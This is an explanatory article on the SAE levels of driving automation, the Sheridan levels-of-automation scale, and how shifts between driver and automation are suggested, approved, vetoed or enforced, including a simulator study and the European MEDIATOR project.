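# Levels of driving automation and how changes between them are suggested to drivers or enforced

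## The SAE levels and what it means to change level

Driving automation uses hardware and software to do part or all of the driving of a road vehicle for a sustained time. Some systems keep a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead while the driver supervises. Others let the driver look away in slow motorway traffic, and driverless taxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Engineers, carmakers and regulators classify these systems on a six-level scale that begins at Level 0, where a person does all the driving. The standards organisation SAE International (SAE stands for Society of Automotive Engineers) publishes the scale as document J3016.

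In most cars with such systems, the driver and the automation share the work, and the split can change several times on one trip. A change up or down between levels is called a shift. A shift is a takeover when the driver takes control from the automation and a handover when the automation takes control from the driver. A shift has to be proposed and may need approval, and something has to happen if the driver does not respond.

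### The driving task, the design domain and the fallback

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the current edition of J3016, starts from a definition of driving. The driving task (SAE's full term is the dynamic driving task) is everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic. It has six parts:

- steering
- accelerating and braking
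- watching the road, which includes recognising objects and events and getting ready to respond to them
- carrying out the response
- planning manoeuvres, such as overtaking
- making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals

The driving task does not include choosing the destination, route or departure time. SAE groups watching and responding together as "object and event detection and response", and the most important division between the levels depends on whether the driver or the system does this.

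A system counts as driving automation only if it performs part of the driving task continuously. Automatic emergency braking acts for a moment and does not change the driver's role, so a car with only this feature is at Level 0. Conventional cruise control is also Level 0, because it holds a set speed whatever the car in front does. Adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the speed to keep a gap, is Level 1.

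The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which a feature is designed to work, such as kinds of road, speeds, weather, time of day and the presence of lane markings. One of SAE's examples is a feature for slow traffic on access-controlled freeways, in fair weather and with the road in good repair. The boundary of an ODD can be unclear. SAE describes a feature that needs visible lane lines but can continue for a while where they have faded, by using its map and following the vehicle ahead. It requests that the driver take over only if the lines stay faded. Because the system determines when to make that request, the driver may have no way of telling how close it is to doing so.

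SAE separates the conditions in which a feature can operate from how driving is divided between the human and the system, so a higher level does not mean more sophisticated technology. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades because almost nothing unexpected can get in their way. A Level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather would be much harder to build.

The fallback is the person or system that must act when a feature fails or reaches the edge of its domain (SAE uses the word for the act itself). A human fallback can keep driving if the car still works. An automated fallback brings the car to a minimal risk condition, SAE's term for a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash. It does this with a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as stopping in the lane or pulling onto the hard shoulder with the hazard lights on.

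### Levels 0 to 4

Who steers and controls the speed, who watches the road, and who is the fallback? The answers give the level.

| Level | SAE's name | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver assistance | The system does one, the driver the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver |
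| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | The person in the driver's seat, when the system calls |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System |

Features at Levels 1 to 4 all have a limited domain. A Level 5 feature would do all the driving wherever a typically skilled person can drive. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) describes that goal as hard to achieve and places Waymo's driverless cars at Level 4.

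The table omits that Level 1 and Level 2 systems can detect some things, such as a car they are following. However, they cannot recognise or respond to every event, and the driver has to handle the rest. SAE therefore classes both levels as "driver support" and uses the term "automated driving system" only for Level 3 and above.

At Level 3 the person in the driver's seat becomes a "fallback-ready user" rather than the driver. This is SAE's term for someone who is qualified and able to drive and who will notice and respond to a request to take over. Some Level 3 features can stop the car safely by themselves, for instance when there is a clear shoulder to pull onto. Such a feature is still Level 3, not Level 4, if it needs a human even some of the time within its domain, say on a bridge with no shoulder. At Level 4 the person in the driver's seat is a passenger and may sleep.

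### One car, several levels

By SAE's definitions, a level describes a feature while it is on, so it is wrong to call a vehicle "a Level 2 car". *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (Fernández Llorca, 2021) calls applying a level to the whole vehicle a common misconception. SAE gives the example of one car with adaptive cruise control at Level 1, motorway assistance at Level 2, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and automated valet parking at Level 4. The driver uses these features one after another, and the car is at Level 0 when they are all off.

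Suppose a commuter has a car with a Level 2 motorway feature and a Level 3 traffic-jam feature. She drives from home to the motorway by hand, at Level 0. On the motorway she presses a button, and the car begins to steer and keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. The car is now at Level 2, and she still has to watch the road. After some kilometres the traffic slows to a crawl, and the car offers the traffic-jam feature in a dashboard message. She presses the button again. The car is now at Level 3, and she answers her email on her phone.

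Twenty minutes later the jam clears. Free-flowing traffic is outside the feature's domain, so the car sounds a chime and displays a red message to take the wheel. It keeps driving for some seconds while she puts the phone down, looks up and works out what is around her. Then she steers, the feature switches off, and she drives the rest of the way by hand. Her trip has included three levels and three changes of level, two up and one down.

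If she had fallen asleep in the jam, the feature would still be Level 3 in SAE's scheme and she would still be the fallback-ready user, because the manufacturer assigns the level based on the roles it intends. For the same reason, a Level 4 prototype remains Level 4 while a test driver supervises it. SAE holds that no outside test could establish a feature's level.

So the level alone doesn't guarantee that the person can do her part. Driver fitness is her ability to drive safely, now or within a given time. Driver monitoring senses her eyes, hands or posture to assess her attention and fitness. SAE considers monitoring useful mainly at Levels 2 and 3. This is because it has seen little misuse of Level 1 features in the field, and from Level 4 up the system can bring the car to a safe stop without anyone's help.

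### Switching on and switching off

For each level, SAE International's J3016 lists what the person and the system do, including who switches what on and off. J3016 describes these roles but doesn't require anyone to follow them, so a feature that departs from them is at most mislabeled.

At **Levels 1 and 2**, the driver decides when to switch the feature on and off. The feature disengages as soon as the driver wants it to, and the driver must be ready to take over the whole driving task immediately. SAE does not require these features to prevent drivers from using them on unsuitable roads, whereas all features at Levels 3 and 4 enforce the limits of their domain and prevent their use outside it.

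At **Level 3**, the system can be turned on only inside its domain, and the driver decides whether to turn it on. It must then recognise when the domain is about to end and when it has a fault. In either case it issues a timely "request to intervene", keeps driving for "at least several seconds", and switches off "an appropriate time" after the request. SAE gives no figures for these times. If the driver wants control back when there has been no request, the system gives it up immediately, because she may feel a fault that the system does not monitor, such as a broken suspension part, and need to act on it.

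At **Level 4**, the system may prompt the passenger to drive as it nears the edge of its domain. If nobody responds, it stops the car safely. It switches off only after such a stop or once a person is driving, and it may delay giving back control when the passenger asks for it.

Moving up a level always takes a human decision in this scheme. At every level, the driver, or the dispatcher of a driverless fleet, decides whether to engage the system, and SAE describes no move up that the automation starts by itself. Either the human or the system can start a move down.

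### The line between Level 2 and Level 3

The step from Level 2 to Level 3 moves one more part of the task, along with its planning, from the person to the system, but it determines whether the person is driving at all. In a 2021 interview with SAE International, Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, said the aim was to draw "a very bright line" between Levels 0 to 2 and Levels 3 to 5. Her example was Super Cruise, a General Motors feature that steers and controls speed while the driver's hands are off the wheel. It is Level 2 because it does not guarantee a warning when something goes wrong. The driver has to be ready to respond "with or without notice" if, for example, another car cuts in or something falls off a truck.

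A driver therefore can't infer anything from the absence of an alert at Level 2, whereas at Level 3 she can take it to mean that she can go on with her email. The exception is an obvious mechanical failure, which SAE expects a fallback-ready user to react to even without an alert. A burst tyre that pulls the car to the left is obvious enough, but glass falling out of a door mirror is not, and it doesn't affect the system's driving anyway. SAE distinguishes this receptivity from monitoring by comparing it to noticing a ringing telephone without having watched the phone.

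Because Level 3 users are promised a warning before they have to take over, the system must also handle emergencies itself and ask them to take over only afterwards. According to Wendling, it makes no sense to hand back the driving task when safety is at stake and time is short, and German law already reflects this. If the vehicle ahead of our commuter brakes hard in the jam, her car must brake without her help. At Level 2, she might have to step in.

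Carmakers and suppliers have made the boundary between Levels 2 and 3 less clear by using the label "Level 2+". Wendling rejects the label: "There are no in-betweens!" A system that does the whole driving task but makes occasional mistakes, so that someone has to keep paying attention, is Level 2. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, cite a finding that 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car before the first car with a Level 3 system had reached the European market. They expect users to find it even harder to tell Level 3 from newer Level 2 systems, which allow hands off the wheel and may start lane changes by themselves.

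A drop from Level 3 to Level 2 can be risky because the driver could easily miss it unless the car makes the change clear. The car keeps steering and braking as before, so the drop may not feel any different to her, but she must now put her phone away and watch the road. A drop from Level 3 to Level 0 is easier to notice because she can feel the car stop steering.

### Suggesting, demanding and enforcing

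Five terms describe how a shift comes about.

| Term | Meaning | On the commuter's journey |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested shift | A proposed change of level that the driver may accept, reject or ignore | The dashboard message offers the jam feature |
| Driver approval | An act by which the driver accepts a proposed change before it takes effect | She presses the button to accept the offer |
| Transition demand | A call to the driver to take over that she must answer | The chime and red message when the jam clears |
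| Enforced shift | A change of level that the system itself carries out, with or without the driver's earlier approval | She ignores the chime, and the car brakes to a stop and switches the feature off |
| Override | The driver takes control by steering, braking or accelerating, without a prompt | In the jam she dislikes how close a lorry is and brakes |

A suggestion and a demand can look much alike on a dashboard, but they differ in what happens when the driver does nothing. If she ignores the offer of the jam feature, she stays at Level 2 and no harm follows. The chime means that the car is about to enter conditions its automation cannot handle, so if she ignores it, something other than her consent has to determine what happens next.

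SAE's "request to intervene" is a transition demand, and the term applies only at Level 3. A Level 4 motorway feature may sound a similar alert before the exit, but SAE does not count this as a request to intervene because the car will stop safely even if the passenger sleeps through it. By the definitions above, the alert is a suggested shift. A passenger who ignores it may end up parked short of her destination, which is a nuisance but much less serious than an unanswered demand at Level 3.

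SAE defines no term for the suggested shift or for driver approval. Its nearest equivalent to the enforced stop in the table is the "failure mitigation strategy", a controlled stop in the car's own path after a Level 3 user has failed to respond for a prolonged time. SAE assigns this stop to the vehicle, not the automated driving system, and places it outside the scope of the levels, so a car that stops in its lane this way has not performed a Level 4 fallback.

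The first shift of the commute fits none of the five terms. The driver chose to switch on the Level 2 feature herself. The car had not proposed it, so she had nothing to approve. Drivers begin many shifts this way, and under SAE's definitions it is the ordinary way to start a feature.

### How the scale developed

SAE issued J3016 in January 2014 and revised it in September 2016, June 2018 and April 2021, with little change to its basic structure. The 2016 revision kept the original names, numbers and functional distinctions, and mainly clarified the criteria for Levels 0 to 2 and what the scale covers (SAE International, 2016). The first edition used "driving mode" for roughly what is now called the operational design domain. SAE later dropped the phrase as imprecise.

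SAE produced the 2021 edition jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes a technically equivalent text under its own number. This edition clarified the distinction between Levels 3 and 4 and added terms for people who assist a vehicle remotely. Wendling gives the example of a driverless car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle. If someone in an operations centre steers the car around the obstacle with a joystick, that person is driving remotely and the car's feature is Level 3. If the person instead sends instructions that the car carries out by itself, the feature is Level 4.

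In *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community*, Eley, King and colleagues (2024) describe J3016 as gradually broadening over its first ten years, from a common technical vocabulary to one that included human roles and, later, fleets and remote assistance centres.

A successor to the 2021 edition is in preparation. The British Standards Institution's catalogue still listed ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) as "Current, Under Review" in September 2026. The German standards institute's entry for the successor, DIN's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, lists it as a committee draft and dates the start of work to August 2023.

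### What the scale leaves out

The most common complaint about J3016 is that it classifies the machine and covers little of what the driver experiences. Kim and colleagues call its perspective vehicle-centric. They held a workshop with seven experts from universities, public bodies and the car industry, and also looked at press coverage and owners' manuals. In their view, a single number from 0 to 5 combines too much: what the system can do, where it can do it, and what the human has to do. They also find that people read the levels as a ranking in which higher is better, although SAE states that the numbers imply no order of merit. The scale also barely covers arrangements in which person and machine share a task, such as when both act on the steering wheel at once.

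Kim and colleagues acknowledge that seven experts, all based in Europe, are a weak basis for claims about how the standard is used worldwide. Their review of manuals provides stronger evidence. The manuals for several Level 2 systems, including Tesla's Autopilot, Ford's BlueCruise and Cadillac's Super Cruise, use brand names instead of SAE levels. A driver could read the whole manual without learning which side of the bright line she is on, at least in SAE's terms. Specialists make mistakes with the levels too. Kim and colleagues themselves put lane keeping assistance at Level 1, although SAE excludes it by name as a momentary intervention. The function they describe, keeping the car centred, is what SAE lists separately as lane centring.

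Wendling's defence is that J3016 is an engineering standard and "not really aimed at the general public". She presents it as a convention that could have been otherwise but is at least comprehensive and coherent, and she points out that the critics could not even have the argument without its vocabulary. SAE names four purposes for the scale:

- to clarify the role of the human driver, if there is one
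- to settle questions of scope for laws and standards
- to give a framework for technical specifications
- to provide a stable shorthand

This is a fair answer to some of the criticism. The levels are based on how the person and the system divide roles, so it is too simple to say that they describe only the machine.

It is less convincing about audience. Under SAE's own guiding principles, J3016 should be useful in "law, media, and public discourse". SAE also publishes a simplified chart for consumers, which it first issued in 2016 and has redrawn several times (SAE International, *SAE updates J3016 automated driving graphic*, 2019). Wendling concedes that nobody on the team found a correct way to draw the watching-and-responding part of the driving task, which separates Level 2 from Level 3 and is the part a buyer most needs to understand.

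Some attempts at classifying automation focus more on the driver. Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute uses the terms assisted, automated and autonomous driving and links each to what the user has to do. The European research project MEDIATOR reduced the levels to a few modes so that there would be less confusion about which one is active. Kim and colleagues favour two layers, a detailed one for experts and a handful of plain modes for everyone else, but admit that a clearly better scheme is hard to produce. Earlier researchers looked for better names for the levels and found no optimal wording for Levels 2, 3 and 4.

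A gap that matters more for shifts is the lack of requirements for a safe transition from one level to another. Fernández Llorca, who defends the scale as "a very solid basis", lists this among the known problems of the 2018 edition, along with its failure to specify what should happen when a Level 3 driver does not respond. The 2021 edition describes a stop in the lane for that case, but only as something a vehicle "may have". J3016 defines precisely who does what before and after a shift, but it leaves regulators and manufacturers to decide how long the driver gets, how the car should communicate with her and whether her refusal has any effect.

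Some researchers have turned to an older, ten-level scale of human-automation interaction by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, which has more room for shared control. But Kim and colleagues report a 2025 study in which that scale was also confusing to interpret and apply.

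## The Sheridan scale: suggestion, approval and veto

J3016 defines who drives before and after a change of level. Sheridan's older scale can describe how much say the driver has in making that change. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. It set out a ten-level scale for dividing a decision between an operator and a computer, from a computer that gives no help to one that ignores the operator.

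### The ten steps

The table paraphrases Sheridan's simplified 1992 wording of the scale, as given in Inagaki's *Adaptive Automation* (2003). Engineers usually call the steps "levels", but they do not correspond to SAE's levels.

| Step | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person does everything |
| 2 | Lists all the possible actions |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
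| 4 | Suggests one action |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to tell the person |
| 10 | Does everything by itself and ignores the person |

Up to step 4, the person carries out the action. At step 5 the computer carries it out if the person approves, and at step 6 it does so unless the person objects in time. From step 7 up, the person finds out afterwards, if at all. *A theoretical framework for designing human-centered automotive automation systems* (Muslim and Itoh, 2018) also lists a step 6.5, at which the computer announces an action and then carries it out without waiting for an answer.

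Aircraft use steps 4 and 6. When two airliners are on course to collide, a warning system calls out an instruction such as "climb". The pilots should respond within five seconds, but they may disregard the instruction if they are sure it is wrong. The system cannot move the controls itself, and Inagaki places it at step 4. Some combat aircraft have a system at step 6 that prevents them from flying into the ground. It first gives a "pull-up" warning, and if the pilot does not respond, it takes control and flies an escape manoeuvre.

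### What silence means

Suppose the commuter's next car has a Level 3 feature for free-flowing motorway traffic. She is reading at 100 km/h when the car's map shows roadworks 2 km ahead, a little over a minute away. The feature cannot handle roadworks, so she has to be driving by then. The middle steps of the scale would work like this:

- **Step 4:** A message recommends that she take over. She has to take the wheel and switch off the automation herself.
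- **Step 5:** A message offers to switch off the automation, and she presses a button to accept.
- **Step 6:** A message announces that the automation will switch off in ten seconds, and she can press a button to cancel.

If the driver doesn't respond to a suggested change in automation level, a car that needs approval stays at the current level, while a car that only offers a veto makes the change. In both cases, the car responds the same way whether the driver agrees, is undecided, didn't hear the chime or is asleep.

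Neither rule is safe for these roadworks. If the driver is asleep, approval keeps the automation running towards a stretch of road it cannot handle, and veto leaves nobody driving the car. The car needs a transition demand and a plan in case she never answers. Sheridan returned to this problem 40 years after the original report in *A Critique of the SAE Conditional Driving Automation Definition* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2018), which concludes that SAE's definition of Level 3 is incomplete and that its scale lacks at least one important level.

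The risks are different when the shift is from manual driving to automation. Suppose she is driving by hand and the queue before the roadworks suits a traffic-jam feature. If she doesn't respond to the message, she keeps driving under approval, but under veto the automation starts, and she may be startled to feel the car steering if she missed the message. SAE's scheme has no handover in which automation starts unless the driver objects.

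### Who decides and who drives

According to Muslim and Itoh, Sheridan's scale applies in any field and describes how much authority to decide and act a person has delegated to a machine, whereas SAE's describes what the automation in a road vehicle can do and is responsible for.

A system can therefore be low on one scale and high on the other. Automatic emergency braking is at SAE Level 0, but it brakes without the driver's approval, which puts it above step 5 on the Sheridan scale. A Level 3 feature could drive for an hour and still ask for approval before every lane change.

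Neither scale specifies whether the driver can override the system's actions. Muslim and Itoh compare two systems that act without the driver's approval. One is a cruise control that switches itself on above a certain speed, which the driver can override at any time. The other brakes just before a crash, and the driver may not be able to override it. A designer therefore has to specify the right to override separately from the right to approve.

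Critics have also objected to the scale's single dimension. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split the work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, so that a system could have a different level of automation for each. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls the one-dimensional scale "mind-limiting" and argues that designers should aim for both high automation and high human control. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, question how well such scales predict human performance, and so doubt that the scales help anyone design highly automated systems.

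Researchers in other fields still use the scale. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) applies it to data-analysis software and finds only five of the ten steps in the systems it covers. The objections are serious for predicting how well people will perform at step 6 compared with step 5. They matter less for the distinction between approval and veto. A designer has to choose between the two for any shift that the car proposes and carries out.

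### Four kinds of control transition

*Human factors of transitions in automated driving* (Lu, Happee and colleagues, 2016) classifies changes of control into four kinds, according to who starts the change and who is in control afterwards.

| | Driver in control afterwards (takeover) | Automation in control afterwards (handover) |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver starts the change** | She switches off adaptive cruise control | She switches on adaptive cruise control |
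| **Automation starts the change** | The system reaches its limits and calls her back | The system takes over because she is having a heart attack |

They also separate optional changes from mandatory ones. A change is optional if no rule or incapacity requires it, as when a driver switches cruise control on or off in easy traffic. It is mandatory if whoever is in control cannot continue or must give up control under a rule. For example, a driver who notices a fault that the car has not reported must take over, and one who suddenly feels ill must let the automation drive.

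Lu and colleagues count six types rather than eight because they treat every change that the automation starts as mandatory. Software follows its designers' rules and has no preference about who drives. Under one such rule, a traffic-jam feature switches off when the driver's hands have been off the wheel for too long (10 to 30 seconds in the systems of the time, depending on the manufacturer).

In this scheme, a change that the car suggests is still driver-initiated, because the driver makes the decision. Muslim and Itoh likewise call a change at step 5 human-initiated and a change at any higher step machine-initiated, but *When terminology hinders research* defines the initiator as whoever requests the change. The commuter who accepted her car's offer of the jam feature made a driver-initiated change by the first definition and an automation-initiated one by the second, so counts of "automation-initiated"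 changes from different studies may not be comparable.

Who starts the change also affects how dangerous it is. A driver who chooses to take over is usually ready to drive. When the automation starts a takeover, it has to get her ready first, and Lu and colleagues warn that a late or poor response could cause an accident. The step 6 message about the roadworks would start this kind of takeover, with no check that she was ready.

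### A simulator test of approval and veto

In *Changing Lanes with Conditional Driving Automation* (2024), a report from the Japan Automobile Research Institute's journal, Muslim, Abe and colleagues compared approval and veto directly. They built four versions of a Level 3 system, spanning steps 3 to 6 of the scale. Three of them issued a "request to engage", which involves the driver in a decision when traffic changes but the situation is not critical. Unlike a transition demand, it does not require her to drive.

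Forty drivers aged 22 to 69, half of them women, each used all four versions in a moving simulator, in varying order. The car drove itself at 60 km/h on a straight two-lane highway until it came up behind traffic moving at 20 km/h, while cars in the passing lane continued at 60 km/h. Every version slowed the car and displayed a congestion notice. In the versions with a request, the request followed four seconds later and lasted six seconds.

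| Step | Request | If the driver does nothing | What the 40 drivers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | The car stays in the slow lane | 36 took over, and 34 of them changed lanes; 4 did nothing |
| 4 | Advises her to take over and overtake | The car stays in the slow lane | 37 took over and changed lanes; 3 did nothing |
| 5 | Asks permission to overtake | The car stays in the slow lane | 36 approved; 2 took over and changed lanes; 2 did nothing |
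| 6 | Announces that the car will overtake in six seconds | The car overtakes | 25 let it go ahead; 15 vetoed, and 12 of them then took over |

The request at step 4 was the only proposal to change the level of automation. At steps 5 and 6, the drivers approved or vetoed a manoeuvre, and the car stayed at Level 3 unless they took over.

The car overtook 36 times under approval (step 5) and 25 times under veto (step 6), so drivers did not just go along with the default, which would have led to more overtaking under veto. All 25 drivers who let the car overtake at step 6 also gave approval at step 5, as did 11 of the 15 who vetoed. Drivers said that six seconds was too short to decide whether to cancel while faster cars were passing beside them. They also had six seconds under approval, but they could choose when to press the button, and the car did not overtake if the time ran out.

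Muslim and colleagues also tracked the drivers' eyes and found that they looked away from the road less at steps 5 and 6 than at steps 3 and 4, with no significant difference between approval and veto. Everyone who changed lanes by hand first checked the right mirror for at least two seconds. However, 11 drivers at step 5 approved the manoeuvre without checking the mirror, and six drivers at step 6 did not check it before the car changed lanes. According to the study's abstract, approval let drivers confirm that the next lane was clear, but almost a third of those who approved did not check the mirror, so their approval was little evidence that overtaking was safe.

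The time gap to vehicles in the passing lane averaged about half a second at steps 5 and 6, compared with 1.1 seconds at step 3 and a recommended three seconds. There were no crashes, but the researchers call these gaps critical and warn that such designs could reduce safety for other road users.

The evidence for approval is weaker in the ratings than in the drivers' behaviour. On a scale from 0 to 10, drivers trusted the veto version significantly less than the versions at steps 3 and 4, and they preferred those two to both versions that could overtake by themselves. The abstract says that drivers trusted and accepted approval more than veto, but the paper reports no significant difference between the two on either rating. Lane changes also began later under veto than under approval, but the veto version was built to wait out the six seconds, so the delay is weak evidence about the drivers.

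These were easy conditions, with daylight, light traffic in the passing lane and no emergencies. The researchers had also told the drivers to pay attention to the display, which someone answering email at Level 3 might not do. The study is decent evidence that alert drivers would rather give permission than have to respond before a countdown ends, but it doesn't show which rule works better for a driver who is distracted or asleep.

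### Who has the final authority

Under the principle of human-centred automation, the operator must keep final authority over the machine, and only she may decide when a task passes between them. One practical reason is that computers fail, so if the computer can reassign tasks, the operator may have to monitor it constantly on top of her other work.

Researchers disagree about whether a veto satisfies this principle. Inagaki accepts steps up to 5 and counts step 6 as a violation, while Muslim and colleagues treat step 6 as the borderline but still call it human-centred. Much depends on whether the driver can use the veto. It comes close to approval for an alert driver with time to look around, but is useless to a driver who is asleep.

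Inagaki doubts that a human should always have the final say, because people sometimes cannot act fast enough. For example, if an engine fails during take-off, the pilots have one or two seconds to notice the alert, analyse the situation, decide whether to abort and start slowing the aircraft. The argument draws on a 1988 observation by Rouse, a researcher on computer aids for pilots, that people have the least attention to spare for an aid when they most need its help. Someone with enough capacity to instruct and monitor the aid could probably do the task without it.

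A machine might also need authority to complete an action that a person has started. In 1995 a Boeing 757 crashed near Cali in Colombia after its pilots reacted at once to a ground warning but forgot to retract the speed brake, which they had extended. Inagaki argues that an automatic mechanism could have prevented the crash by retracting the brake when the pilots applied full thrust, since it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting full thrust with the brake extended.

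The experiments that Inagaki reviews gave mixed results on whether people should decide for themselves when to switch on the automation. In a 1991 study, people managed one of their tasks more efficiently when they did. A 1994 study found that leaving the choice to them might work less well than automatic switching when the workload could change abruptly, and in a 1993 study tired people were less likely to switch the automation on when they should have. Inagaki and two colleagues also simulated an emergency procedure at a nuclear power plant at steps 5, 6 and 7 of the scale. Step 6 was fastest and step 7 put the least mental load on the operator, so approval (step 5) was best on neither measure. Inagaki concludes that there is no clear-cut answer and that the question needs experiments and mathematical models as well as principles.

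In cars, safety and driver acceptance can conflict. Muslim and Itoh describe a 2014 study of two systems to stop drivers from changing lanes into another vehicle. One stiffened the steering wheel but still let the driver push through, and the other briefly overrode the driver's steering. The override was better for safety, but drivers accepted the stiffer wheel more readily. Lu and colleagues recommend that automation act without consent only when a person would otherwise get hurt.

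To follow that advice, a car has to work out whether the driver can still act. Inagaki describes three ways for a machine to determine when to step in. The simplest is to react to a defined event, such as an imminent collision, but the same event can overload one person and not another. Measuring the person, for instance by heart rate or pupil size, adapts better to the individual, but some people will not want to wear sensors constantly, and a measurement may come only after the person needed help. A model of how people perform could in principle predict trouble earlier, but an accurate one is hard to build.

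## The MEDIATOR project: a system that decides who should drive

In the MEDIATOR project, which ran from May 2019 to April 2023, a European consortium worked on a system that would continuously assess the driver and the automation and shift control towards whichever was fitter to drive. The European Commission co-funded the project, and SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, coordinated it. The partners included universities, suppliers and the carmaker Stellantis. MEDIATOR combined measuring the driver with predicting how she will perform, two of the methods Inagaki describes for determining when a machine should step in.

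### The fitness plane

van Nes, Christoph and van Schagen (2025), in *How to navigate the intermediate levels of vehicle automation?*, present the project's central idea as a plane with driver fitness on one axis and automation fitness on the other. Driver fitness falls when she is tired, distracted or upset. Automation fitness falls when heavy rain disrupts a sensor, say, or the lane markings have worn away. Both can change several times on one trip, and each corner of the plane calls for a different response.

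| | Automation fit | Automation unfit |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver fit** | Either can drive. The driver chooses, and the automation may offer to take over for her comfort | The driver should take control |
| **Driver unfit** | The automation should take control, or offer to | Neither can drive safely, and the car should stop |

The driving context is a third dimension, because a driver who is alert enough for an empty motorway may not be alert enough for a busy junction. van Nes and colleagues want the system to look ahead and keep at least one of the driver and the automation fit to drive, because they don't consider stopping a satisfactory answer when both are unfit.

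The plane shows who should drive but not who has the authority to make the change. Van Nes and colleagues write that when the driver is unfit and the automation is fit, the automation "should (offer to) take the control". The bracketed words leave open whether the automation suggests the change or enforces it.

### The five parts of the system

The first part assesses the driver's fatigue, distraction and comfort. *Guidelines for monitoring degraded driver performance* (Ahlström, De Winkel and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes fatigue caused by having too much or too little to do from fatigue caused by lack of sleep or the time of day. The same measurements detect both, but the remedies differ. More automation helps a driver worn out by heavy traffic. A driver bored on an empty road needs more to do, and only sleep helps one who is short of sleep. A fatigue reading alone therefore cannot show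 whether a handover would help.

The project's most elaborate test car detected distraction with an eye tracker and a two-second "buffer", which Fiorentino, Ahlström and colleagues (2023) describe in *Results of the on-road studies*. The buffer drains while the driver looks away from the road and refills when she looks back, with an extra second for glances at the mirrors or instruments. The system treats the driver as distracted when the buffer is empty, which can happen after one long look at a phone or a series of short ones with too little time looking at the road between them.

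The second part monitors the automation's sensors and active functions and predicts how long they can handle the road ahead. Three companies (Zenseact, Veoneer and Cygnify) and the universities of Chemnitz and Delft built this part, according to Connected Automated Driving's *MEDIATOR behind the scenes* (2022). The third part supplies the driving context, such as weather, road condition and traffic.

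The decision logic uses all this to rate the driver and the automation as sufficient, degraded or insufficient, and then selects an action. Students at Delft University of Technology also built models of this logic. The logic has to balance safety against comfort. If a phone call is distracting the driver, ending it at once would be safest but might infuriate her, so the system can begin gently and become more intrusive. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3*, the project's final summary on the European Commission's research portal, says that the decision logic recommends switches between levels, triggers corrective actions such as fatigue alerts, and enforces emergency actions. By that list, an ordinary change of level is only a recommendation, even though the project describes its aim as giving control to whichever of the two is fitter to drive.

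The fifth part is the interface, which includes displays, voice messages, coloured lights around the cabin and on the steering wheel, a seat belt that vibrates or pulls, a seat cushion that inflates, and a gear lever for choosing the driving mode.

### Four time estimates

Because a transfer takes time, the system must predict fitness as well as assess it in the present. The project therefore defined four estimates: the time until the driver becomes fit, the time until she becomes unfit, and the same two times for the automation. The automation's time to unfitness is the shortest time in which its predicted fitness score would drop below a threshold. For the driver, *Behavioural markers for degraded human performance* linked fatigue and distraction to worse driving, and used those links to set the points at which performance counts as degraded.

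Suppose the commuter is driving manually when she reaches a traffic jam. The figures below are invented, and a zero means the driver or the automation is already in that state.

| Situation | Time to driver fitness | Time to driver unfitness | Time to automation fitness | Time to automation unfitness | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is driving, and the jam suits the automation | 0 | 1 hour | 0 | 20 minutes | Suggested handover |
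| The automation is driving and she is writing an email when dirt starts to cover a camera | 6 seconds | 0 | 0 | 10 seconds | Urgent takeover |
| The same fault occurs while she is asleep | 40 seconds | 0 | 0 | 10 seconds | Emergency stop |

When she reaches the jam, both she and the automation are fit to drive and will stay fit for a while. The only reason to change is her comfort, so the system can suggest the change and let her ignore the suggestion. Once the camera starts to fail, the decision depends on how the automation's time to unfitness compares with the driver's time to fitness. She can be ready four seconds before the automation becomes unfit, which is enough for a takeover but not for a gentle reminder. If she is asleep, neither she nor the automation would be fit to drive for 30 seconds, so a call to take over cannot solve the problem by itself.

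The other two estimates matter when the driver's condition is getting worse. If she will be too drowsy to drive in ten minutes and automation will be available in four, the system can suggest a handover after four minutes. If automation won't be available for fifteen minutes, the car has to keep her alert for longer or get her to stop.

The method depends on predicting how quickly a particular driver can get ready. Ahlström and colleagues list this among the reasons driver monitoring is hard, along with differences between people and between situations. If the driver in the example actually needed twelve seconds instead of six, the urgent takeover would come too late.

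### Three modes and the names drivers see

MEDIATOR defined its modes by how long the driver can stop paying attention.

| Mode | What the driver may do | Rough SAE counterpart | Name in the interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous mediation | Nothing else, because she remains responsible throughout | Up to Level 2 | Manual or Assisted |
| Standby | Brief tasks, such as answering a message, if she can return within seconds | Level 3 | Piloted |
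| Time to sleep | Long tasks or sleep, with a call back some minutes ahead | Level 4 | Piloted |

The match with SAE's levels is loose. Level 4 does not specify how long the passenger can go without driving, and a Level 4 feature that works for five minutes at a time would not let the passenger sleep. Fiorentino and colleagues also state that a driver in "time to sleep" has to take back control on request, which SAE does not require at Level 4.

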